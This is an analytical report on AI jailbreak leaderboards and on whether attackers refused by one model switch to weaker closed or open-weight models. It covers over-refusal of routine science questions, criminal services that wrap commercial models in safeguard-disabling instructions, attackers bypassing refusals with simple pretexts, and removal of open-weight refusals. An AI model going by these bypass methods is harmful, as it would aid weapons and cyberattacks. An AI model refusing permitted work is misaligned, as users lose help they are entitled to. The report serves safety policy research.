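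### Why the rankings disagree

0DIN found GPT-5.4 the easiest model to break in September, but in November it ranked fourth from the top on F5 Labs' index. Both results could be right, because the tests use different attacks. 0DIN uses exploits that researchers had already found and confirmed. If those researchers worked mostly on the most popular chatbots, their exploits would make less popular ones look safer than they are. F5 uses its own set of common attacks, which OpenAI may have defended against more thoroughly.

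Results also depend on whether the attacker keeps trying. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with longer, persistent conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 2.74% of single prompts and 24.68% of conversations. The success rate was more than 54 percentage points higher in conversations for Gemini 3 Pro, but lower for all three of Amazon's Nova models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate for single prompts, 2.19%, but its rate for conversations, 11.16%, was not the lowest. Attacks succeeded about 30 times as often on the worst model as on the best with single prompts and about 11 times as often in conversations, although the difference in percentage points was larger in conversations.

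A gap between two models matters less to an attacker who needs only one success and has time for many attempts. On Gray Swan's chemical weapons test, one attempt has a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon, a fourfold difference. If each attempt were independent of the others, which is unrealistic, 100 attempts would give the attacker about a 76% chance of at least one success against Astra and more than a 99% chance against Neon.

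FAR.AI's 75% threshold can exaggerate the gap between models. FAR.AI would count an attack that works on 80% of requests as universal, but not one that works on 70%, so a modest difference between two models can show up as hundreds of universal jailbreaks on one and none on the other.

Results also depend on which harms a test covers. The index behind F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* covers harmful or policy-violating output in general, whereas FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyberattacks. A developer that guards heavily against those harms but less against rude or dishonest output would do well on FAR.AI's test and poorly on F5's. AISI found this pattern, with much stronger defenses in biology than elsewhere.

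In biology, the divide between two careful companies and two careless ones may not exist. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports on an earlier test of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI). All four companies' models tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. LatchBio has an interest in reporting excessive refusals because it builds tools for biologists, but the result fits with FAR.AI's failure to separate the four models in biology.

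Some tests examine a model and others a whole product. Artificial Analysis sends its requests to closed models through the makers' own services, so it also tests any filters the makers have added. GAO used ordinary consumer accounts, and SpaceXAI objected that a paid American account has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules, according to Raw Story. If so, Grok's safeguards depend partly on who is using it. A model's settings can also matter more than which company made it. When Cisco switched on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks made through long conversations fell by about 45 percentage points.

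Finally, companies change their safeguards without renaming the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, tracks how models respond to biology requests, and its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores shift from one day to the next. Claude Fable 5 is an extreme case. F5 Labs recounts that three days after the model's release in June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw it worldwide. A newly found way of getting the model to write exploit code had prompted the order. The model returned on 1 July with a retrained filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. FAR.AI dates its results to the week of 13 July, when the new filter was already in place. The same attacks might have worked better against the original version.

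GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge or compare safeguards. Each tester therefore makes these choices separately.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap may have narrowed a lot for Grok. Grok 4.5 was about 53 points behind the leader on F5 Labs' index in August, and Grok 4.7 High was fewer than five points behind in late November. But the index is too unstable to prove that the gap narrowed. F5 Labs (2026) scored the older Grok 4.3 at 16.25 in July, the lowest in its comparison of flagship models, and at 70.28 a month later. Either SpaceXAI rebuilt its defenses within weeks or F5 changed something about the test. The "High" in Grok 4.7 High probably refers to a reasoning setting, which could account for part of the improvement.

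Newer versions aren't always safer, either. Outside biology, Timm and colleagues found about as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

Google's lag has lasted longer. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Poetry and the Efficacy of AI Guardrails* (2025) scored Gemini 3 at around 50 last December, far behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. FAR.AI then broke Gemini 3.1 Pro in July. Gray Swan's November results show a smaller lag. Attacks on Gemini 4 Neon succeeded about four times as often as attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra for chemical weapons, and about twice as often for biological weapons. The three testers used different methods, so their results can't establish a trend, but all three placed Google's flagship behind OpenAI's.

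The existence of a gap is the best-supported part of FAR.AI's first step. A government institute, two security vendors and a public contest all found large differences between models, and AISI's data suggest that these differences won't disappear just because models become more capable. The size of the gap is much less certain. The ratio between a weak model and a strong one ranges from about two to nearly forty, depending on whether testers count expert hours, single attempts or whole conversations, and none of these figures confirms FAR.AI's hundredfold gap. The identity of the weakest model is the least reliable part, since a new release, a changed filter or a different set of attacks can alter it within weeks.

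That instability does little to protect the public, because an attacker needs only one model that is weak at the time of the attempt. The attacker still has to find that model, though, and the published rankings would have pointed to Grok 4.5 in August and GPT-5.4 in September.

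## Whether people refused by one model turn to another

A poorly protected model makes misuse more likely only if people who want dangerous help use it. FAR.AI expects some of them to switch to it after a better-protected model refuses them. That is plausible, but the public evidence consists of a few cases, most of which show something slightly different.

Part of the problem is that no company can see what its users do on other companies' models. OpenAI can tell that a user stopped asking ChatGPT about explosives, but not whether that person gave up or opened an account with Grok. Two other habits are easy to mistake for moving to a less-protected model because of a refusal. Many attackers use several models at once, as many programmers do, because one is cheaper or better at a certain task. Many who lose an account open another with the same company.

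### What attackers do after a refusal

The clearest case of switching is in *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, of prompt logs that attackers left on computers. A Spanish-speaking attacker had set up an AI agent to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, apparently to steal cryptocurrency. The agent's model refused. The attacker spent a lot of time trying to get past the refusal, then switched to an "uncensored" model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case the agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal.

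This closely matches FAR.AI's prediction, except that the attacker skipped the poorly protected commercial models and turned to a model with no safeguards.

Other attackers in the same logs kept using the same model. One, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, was building a tool to knock websites offline. The model had already written the basic tool when it began to object, and the attacker kept arguing with it. Another was sending bulk email to millions of addresses. The model described the plan as close to phishing, but stopped objecting after the sender made one unverified claim about where the addresses came from. Attackers have no reason to switch models when a simple assertion like this gets them past the safeguards, and Talos found that most attackers got past them this way.

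Talos doesn't count refusals, so we can't use its cases to estimate what share of attackers switched models. The cases also come from people who kept working long enough to leave a trail. Anyone who gave up after the first refusal would have left much less evidence.

AI companies' threat reports mostly describe attackers who try the same model again. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a hacker linked to China who was refused by Gemini, then gave an innocent-sounding pretext for the request and got an answer. In the same month, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations after deceiving it about the purpose of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (October 2025), however, gives examples of attackers who use several models. One Chinese-speaking group that used ChatGPT for phishing also looked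 into automating more of its work with DeepSeek, though OpenAI doesn't attribute this to a refusal.

A case in OpenAI's February 2026 report comes closer. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's incoming prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The user came back some weeks later for help editing a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI couldn't see whether another model had replaced ChatGPT or a person had done the work without one.

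Banned users often return to the same product. After the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June and that the attacker had then opened a second one. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that account bans are generally weak because resellers make them cheap to get around. He said everyone he knows in China has a Claude account, even though Anthropic doesn't allow people there to open one.

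### A service that does the shopping

Kriminal.ai is a chatbot that its operators sell openly to criminals, with paid plans from $12.99 to $99 a month. They advertise it as an original model with no filters. The security company ThreatDown read the website's code and reports in *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* that the operators rent nearly everything. The code lists Grok as the main engine for all conversations and Claude as an option for long documents. It also lists two models from Mistral and Meta, which Kriminal reaches through a broker called OpenRouter. Kriminal adds instructions to every request that are meant to switch off the underlying model's safeguards.

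The headline of SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) mentions only Grok, but the service, Kriminal, also offers Claude. Its operators may have picked Grok because it was the easiest to break, but they could equally have picked it for its price, since Kriminal charges 10 cents for a message to Grok and 15 cents for one to Claude. Offering Claude at all doesn't fit well with the simplest version of FAR.AI's argument, in which criminals avoid well-protected models. The evidence against that version would be stronger if ThreatDown had shown that Claude answers criminal requests on Kriminal, but ThreatDown reports no such test and couldn't establish how Kriminal gets access to Claude.

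Kriminal is therefore good evidence that criminals use several models, but not that they switch when one refuses them. It does show how switching could become effortless for customers, because the operators can find out which model currently has the weakest safeguards and change suppliers without telling anyone.

This looks like the normal way to sell AI to criminals. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a market that had settled by the end of 2025 on services that jailbreak commercial models, with few genuinely independent ones. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a seller on a criminal forum who offered access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, so a buyer could have access to all three before any of them refused. It is less clear how many people use such services. Kriminal's own website claims 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, an average of only eight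 messages each.

### Boko Haram

The most detailed account of a violent group using AI comes from a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both main factions had set up special units to question the models and pass the answers to commanders. These units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from contacts linked to Islamic State. Ordinary fighters generally had no access.

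The former members said the chatbots sometimes refused, but described this as a manageable nuisance. Trained users found ways around the restrictions, asked outside trainers for help when they got stuck, and moved to another account if a company blocked one. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, also describes them trying again from a different account after a rejection. In all these cases, they kept using the same set of products.

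Only *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes switching between models. According to its summary of the study, members mix tools to get the answers they want, so if one model refuses, they can probably manipulate another. This directly supports FAR.AI's argument, but it is a one-sentence paraphrase, and it is unclear how often anyone switched or which models they switched from and to.

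Juelich draws the same conclusion as FAR.AI. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," she said in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), arguing that one provider's strong safeguards don't make society safer if other companies don't care. But her interviews are at least as consistent with trained users getting around the restrictions on whichever chatbot they were using, in which case they would have had no need to look for the weakest.

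ASIS International notes that most of the AI use in the study dates from 2024, before the leading developers had built the defenses that FAR.AI failed to break. The interviews also rely on the memories of former members, and Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's attacks. The study can't show what such a unit would do if Claude refused every attempt and Grok complied, though it does show that the unit would already have accounts with both and people assigned to keep asking.

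### When offenders move and when they stop

Since the 1970s, criminologists have studied the similar question of whether thieves rob the shop next door when one shop installs cameras. They call this shift displacement, and for a long time many of them assumed it would cancel out most prevention.

Making a crime harder to commit usually doesn't move it elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Crime had moved in 26% of the 574 observations in those evaluations. In 27%, crime also fell among targets that the measure didn't cover, perhaps because offenders didn't know where the protection ended. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the crime that moved with the crime prevented, and where crime did move to nearby places, the increase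 there tended to be smaller than the reduction.

The 26% is the share of observations in which researchers saw any displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. Individual cases range from almost none of the crimes moving to almost all of them.

Motorcycle theft in West Germany is close to the extreme in which nobody blocked from one target turns to another. In 1980 the police began fining riders without helmets on the spot, which made it hard to steal a motorcycle on impulse, since few people carry a helmet with them. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) reports that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to 54,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000. Even if all the extra car thefts were by people who would otherwise have stolen motorcycles, they replaced only about 6% of the missing motorcycle thefts.

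Steering locks in Britain came close to the other extreme, and they are a much more worrying comparison for AI. From 1971 new cars had to have them, but older cars did not. *Crime as Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976) found that new cars' share of car thefts in London fell from about 21% in 1969 to 5% in 1973. Total thefts did not fall, because thieves took older cars. West Germany had required the locks on all cars, and thefts there dropped substantially.

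Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke argued in *Understanding Crime Displacement* (1987) that offenders move to an alternative when it offers a similar reward for similar skill, effort and risk. This helps explain the difference between the two cases. An old car does the same job as a new one, is parked on the same street, and is easy to recognise as old. A car is a poor replacement for a motorcycle if the thief doesn't know how to break into a car.

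Aircraft hijacking shows that whether people switch methods can also depend on who they are. American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973. William Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking*, counted 11 hijackings from 1973 to 1976 and estimated that there would have been between 41 and 67 more without the screening and the higher chance of capture. Many earlier hijackers had wanted a flight to Cuba or a ransom, and had few other ways to get one. Terrorist groups wanted hostages and publicity, which they could get in other ways. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased.

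### How AI models compare

On most of these conditions, switching between AI models looks more like switching from a car with a steering lock to one without. A refused user can open another chatbot in minutes, often for free, and paste in the same question. This takes no new skill, and the second model may be nearly as capable as the first. Most of the measures that Guerette and Bowers reviewed protected physical places, where an offender who moves on has to travel, learn a new area and perhaps stand out. Their average is therefore probably too optimistic for AI.

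But in FAR.AI's own data, even Grok 4.5 refused nearly all of the harmful requests when no jailbreak was used. Someone who just copies a refused question from Claude into Grok will therefore usually be refused again, which FAR.AI does not address in its argument.

That makes switching harder than it looks. The attacker has to choose a weaker model and find a jailbreak that works on it. Someone who doesn't find the jailbreak may never learn that the model was weak, whereas anyone can see that a car is old. But Talos' logs suggest that some cyber requests need very little persuasion, and services like Kriminal supply the model and the jailbreak together.

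Unlike a thief who finds a car locked, a user who is refused may also worry, because the company knows at least their email address or payment card and may have kept the conversation. Some users will take this as a warning and stop, while others will see a reason to switch to a model they can run privately. ThreatDown counted 6,644 downloadable models advertised as free of guardrails.

The chance that a refusal ends an attempt, *q*, was close to 1 for German motorcycle thieves and close to 0 for British car thieves. There isn't enough evidence to estimate *q* for AI, but it very likely varies from person to person. An average would be misleading if the few people with a low *q* are the ones who can do the most damage.

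### Who is likely to switch

Individuals acting alone, especially on impulse, seem the least likely to switch models. They may know only one chatbot, and have no jailbreak and nobody to ask for help. Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND, quoted in ADF Magazine, thinks that cutting off information may disrupt a lone person with few resources. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace similarly says in SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* that guardrails "can reduce opportunistic misuse" but are not a complete defense.

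However, not every lone attacker is impulsive. The Tumbler Ridge attacker got around a ban and carried out the shooting eight months after it was imposed. Lone attackers also don't always need help that a model would refuse. DW reports that a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto, which better refusals on explosives would not have prevented.

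Criminals who work for profit will probably switch models whenever doing so is profitable. Time spent arguing with a model costs them money, and vendors already sell alternatives. The attacker in Talos' logs who moved to an uncensored model belongs in this group. But the same motive can also lead them away from AI misuse altogether, because if one fraud becomes too much trouble, another may be just as profitable.

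Organised terrorist groups may be slower to start, but they are well equipped to keep trying after a refusal. Boko Haram's units had several subscriptions, spare accounts and trainers. Such a group can try six models in an afternoon, and one failed attempt takes few resources compared with the attack it is planning. The hijacking data suggest that it might also change its attack instead of switching models. That would still be displacement, though giving up on a pathogen and going back to conventional bombs would be a good outcome. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that some former members said Boko Haram had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past, while its use of AI remained conventional.

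States can switch models most easily, but they also have the least need to. They can run their own models, hire experts, and spend months breaking a well-protected one. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught chose Claude even though less-protected models were available, presumably because it was good at the job. For an attacker like that, capability may matter more than a few hundred dollars' difference in the cost of a jailbreak. Guerra suggests that higher costs or a greater risk of getting caught may discourage states and well-funded groups.

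FAR.AI's claim therefore seems most convincing for organised criminals and terrorist groups, who are persistent enough to switch but may lack the skill to break the best-protected models. It is weakest for people acting on impulse. Nobody knows how many attempts come from each group, and companies will struggle to find out while each sees only its own logs. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies and government officials with security clearance should pool threat information in one centre. The centre could measure how often people switch models by matching refused users across companies.

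### Does the ranking itself help attackers?

If attackers do try one model after another, publishing a list of the weakest models could help them find one sooner. A price for each model and type of weapon is useful to an attacker who would otherwise have spent a week trying Claude without success.

Someone who learns from FAR.AI's leaderboard that Grok 4.5 is weak still has to find a jailbreak that works. Timm and colleagues describe general kinds of technique, but they abridged the sample conversations they published and left out the jailbreaks. They sent the full transcripts privately to the affected companies. They also note that exact prompts copied from public forums tend to work less well, because developers patch the ones that spread widely.

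Attackers also had other ways to learn which models were weak. F5 Labs had already published scores in July that put an older version of Grok last among the flagship models. Criminal services test models as part of their business, and Islamic State's trainers brought advice on AI to Nigeria in person. According to Newser's *ISIS affiliate pushes recruits to embrace AI*, a publication by an Islamic State affiliate ranked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek, and steered readers to private tools for sensitive questions. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a guide to AI tools that a media group supporting Islamic State shared in April 2025, which focused on security and privacy. These examples show that supporters of Islamic State compare models, but not that they compare them by how readily they refuse.

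This answers the objection for organised attackers, who have their own sources. It is less reassuring about people acting alone, who don't attend training sessions and might well read a headline about a chatbot that anyone can break for $58. A refusal is also most likely to stop these people, so telling them which model to try next could do the most harm. Most would still lack a working jailbreak, which limits the damage.

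The timing is harder to defend. Google and SpaceXAI had at most 16 days to act on the results of FAR.AI's second round of tests before FAR.AI published them. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software commonly give the maker 90 days. A longer delay would have made the results somewhat less relevant, since new models appear every few weeks, and a company can't fix a whole class of weakness as quickly as a single bug. But FAR.AI could have immediately named the companies that did well and held back the domain-by-domain results for the others. That would have kept much of the pressure on developers while telling attackers less.

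## Open-weight models as the least-protected option

The attacker in Talos' logs who switched models after a refusal chose an "uncensored" one. People make such models by downloading an open-weight model and removing its refusals. If everyone's safety depends on the least-protected capable model within reach, open-weight models are the obvious candidates because anyone can download them. FAR.AI's July leaderboard included no open-weight models, and Timm and colleagues don't list this among the limitations of their test.

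FAR.AI's focus on closed models is defensible if open-weight models are too far behind to help with serious harm, but that has become harder to argue since July.

### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

Most of a closed model's protection sits outside the model. Three of the five recommendations Timm and colleagues make to developers work only if whoever runs the model cooperates: monitoring its written reasoning, monitoring its internal signals, and filtering its inputs and outputs. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave all of these out. The developer also can't see the conversation or cut off the user's access.

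Once a model is downloaded, its only remaining safeguard is its training to refuse, which users can undo by changing the parameters. This takes some skill and hardware. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that his team usually needs at least a few weeks to get a new open-weight model working with its retraining systems, which he sees as a modest deterrent. But one person who does the work can publish the altered model for everyone else to download, and ThreatDown's count suggests that many people have done so.

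The developer also can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Anthropic was able to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June and repair it. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people keep the copies they already have. *Security Stress Test* points out that a shared bypass will work on those copies indefinitely. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

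The size of the best open-weight models limits who can run them privately. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most users will therefore rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model, and a host can filter requests and close accounts. But an attacker can look for a host that doesn't, so FAR.AI's problem of the least-protected provider also applies to hosts.

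### FAR.AI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on 24 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. FAR.AI published its test of the model on 9 November. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for harmful help, but with up to 99.4% once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards. The bypass worked in every domain they tested.

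Kimi's 0.3% on plain requests is about as good as the July results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and better than Grok 4.5's. The comparison is rough because FAR.AI may have used different requests for Kimi. Still, anyone who tried only plain requests would have thought Kimi was about as safe as the best closed models.

Gleave said that his team has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak an open-weight model, compared with weeks for the best-protected closed ones. He blames this partly on the extra ways to attack a model whose parameters are public and partly on neglect, since open-weight developers could at least copy the refusal training that closed developers use. A few hours is not unusual for closed models either, and AISI's experts broke some of them faster. The larger difference is that a closed developer can repair its model once it learns of the attack.

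Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI have tested how well safeguards survive attacks that deliberately change a model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard set of these attacks. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that all 21 open-weight models the researchers tested could be modified to get past their protections.

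Some open-weight models barely need modifying. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them. Such tasks are easier to justify than the openly harmful requests that Kimi refused, so the two results don't show that GLM-5.2 is worse protected than Kimi.

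### How far behind they are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a set of tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and the research organisation Epoch AI have done this for general capability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did the same using 17 benchmarks, separating those with public questions from those with private ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Alexander Barry, estimate the lag in cyber capabilities.

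| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
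| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The lag is nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, possibly because developers train their models, on purpose or by accident, on questions that are already online. If so, the three-month figure may understate how far behind Kimi would be on an attacker's unusual problem.

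Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology. The closest is SaferAI's judgement, reported by The Next Web, that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The missing estimate matters because biology was the one domain in which FAR.AI couldn't break any of the four closed models, so attackers there have the most to gain from switching to an open-weight one.

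Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably at least as capable overall as every model in FAR.AI's headline ranking. Counting the 93 days back from Kimi's announcement in October still gives 23 July, after FAR.AI had tested all four models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was capable enough to belong on the leaderboard, Kimi seems to be too.

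Hacking is different. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the older Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack at least once, and that the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could carry out an attack by itself on a small company with poor defenses, once someone had chosen the target and given it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

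Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. The safeguards on Claude or GPT therefore do little to protect a small business with poor security, because an attacker can download a model that is good enough. They do more to protect a bank with a security team, since an attack on it may require abilities that only closed models have.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose every closed model met FAR.AI's proposed minimum, and it kept out all but the most expert attackers. In January, a company releases a closed model with a dangerous new hacking ability. At the current lag of six to seven months, an open-weight model with the same ability would appear in July or August. The attackers who couldn't break the closed model would use that one instead. If the ability spread as fast as general capability does, they would have it by April.

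The minimum therefore only delays attackers' access to each dangerous ability, by about as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. But closed models keep improving, so at any given time the minimum still protects the newest few months of progress, and someone who wants the most capable model still has to get past its safeguards.

The protection lasts for less time if open-weight models catch up. AISI measured their lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Barry's later estimate of 6 to 7 months uses a different measure, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened. Stopping Chinese releases wouldn't remove the time limit, since Amazon's Ergo is only about six months behind.

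The value of a six-month delay depends on what people do with it. A software company with access to the closed model in January can look for and fix the flaws that attackers will be able to find in July. Its customers then have to install the fixes. Gleave said he had heard of hospitals that take more than a year to update their operating systems. Even a hospital that took a year would be exposed for five or six months after the open-weight model arrived.

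Fixing software flaws can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before the updated browser reaches users, so anyone who reads the code can see what was wrong with the version most people still have. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, could turn such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. The attacks needed one click from the victim. Better safeguards on closed models can't prevent this, because attackers can already use GLM-5.3. Browser makers can make such attacks less useful by delivering fixes sooner.

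Defenders were already under visible pressure in October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that month, which some people called "Black October". Lambert thinks the most likely explanation is that efforts to find and patch flaws have sped up, and takes reports of overstretched response teams as a sign that the system is working. If this fairly hopeful reading is right, defenders are using the time they have, but they may not finish before open-weight models catch up.

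A few months help much less in biology. AI may help scientists design a vaccine faster, but people still have to run the trials, manufacture the doses and administer them. For this reason, Gleave is more pessimistic about biology, and he said that safeguards would ultimately do more to give society time to prepare than to prevent misuse completely. That is a more modest aim than the one in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which has a section titled "All of this is fixable".

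### Safeguards that survive the download

Gleave accepts that open-weight models belong on the leaderboard and called their absence an oversight. FAR.AI plans to include them in version 1.1 under a separate standard, because he thinks holding them to the same one would be unfair. He said they are open to more kinds of attack and tend to be less capable.

A more lenient standard for open-weight models may be fair to developers, but FAR.AI's argument is about attackers, who will use whatever works. A model could meet that standard and still be the least-protected capable model available. The point about capability also no longer fits Kimi K3.1 Pro very well, at least outside hacking.

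FAR.AI's work on new defenses offers a better answer. In the short term, Gleave is most optimistic about filtering the data used for pre-training. This is the first and most expensive stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. For example, a developer can remove papers that would help someone make anthrax before training starts. If an attacker then gets past the model's refusals, the model still lacks the knowledge to help.

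The attacker could try to put the knowledge back by training the model on the missing material. Gleave guesses that this might take hundreds of billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), which would cost far more than removing refusals. The attacker would also have to find the right material, and someone who can do that needs the model less.

Gleave says that several scientific papers have validated filtering training data, that the UK's AI Security Institute sponsored some of the research, and that OpenAI used the method for its open-weight gpt-oss models. But it isn't yet common practice, and FAR.AI still wants to find out whether it works close to the frontier. It plans to train near-copies of Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, at about $100,000 per run, and then perhaps a model with 120 billion parameters for about $2 million. Even the larger model would be less than a twentieth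 of the size of Kimi K3. A very capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary science it learned, and filtering can't stop a user from giving the model a document that wasn't in its training data.

Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. Few users will notice if a model knows nothing about weaponising anthrax, but removing everything that could help a hacker may make the model worse at ordinary programming.

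Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training material for Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills, because it didn't want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier praises Moonshot's account as unusually frank, but cautions that it comes from a launch post rather than a technical report.

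Moonshot may not have removed much of the model's hacking ability. It describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with further training, so unless it repeated the pre-training, the new model probably still has whatever K3 learned about hacking at that stage. FAR.AI's 99.4% figure measures how often the model complies, and a compliant model can still be a poor hacker. Running K3.1 Pro through the same simulated network attack as K3 would be more informative. Attackers can also go back to K3 if K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking.

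Gleave mentioned two other methods. One, called gradient routing, trains a model so that its dangerous knowledge collects in one part. The developer can then leave that part out of the public release and give it only to trusted users. The other, tamper-resistant training, tries to tie a model's refusals so closely to its abilities that removing the refusals ruins the model.

The evidence for tamper resistance is weaker. CFG, a European think tank, notes that researchers have criticised such methods for making models less useful or being too easy to get around, but CFG thinks it is far too early to dismiss them. Saad Hossain, who led the TamperBench study, told the University of Waterloo that current defenses "don’t yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a model stays safe once anyone can modify it.

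Gleave says filtering is promising, and he gives two reasons why more developers haven't adopted it. Pre-training is so expensive that nobody wants to change a method that works, and developers of closed models can rely on other defenses. He expects open-weight developers to adopt it first because they have fewer options. FAR.AI is starting a $2 million grant programme for research on making open-weight models safer.

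If every leading open-weight developer filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, open-weight models would fall much further behind closed models in that domain than they are in general, and good safeguards on closed models would protect the public for longer. But one capable open-weight model trained on unfiltered data would be enough to end this added protection, and its developer could not recall it after release.

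### The case for open weights

Nobody at FAR.AI seems to want open-weight models to disappear. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) credits them with "huge benefits" for innovation and privacy, among other things, but warns that bad actors can "trivially subvert" their safeguards. Gleave said it would be a real shame to lose them. FAR.AI also needed open-weight models to prepare the technical questions for its leaderboard.

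Open-weight models also benefit ordinary users. According to The Decoder, the advantages AISI lists include lower costs and the ability to adapt a model or run it without sending data to the provider. Users can also build on an open-weight model without worrying that somebody will change it or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

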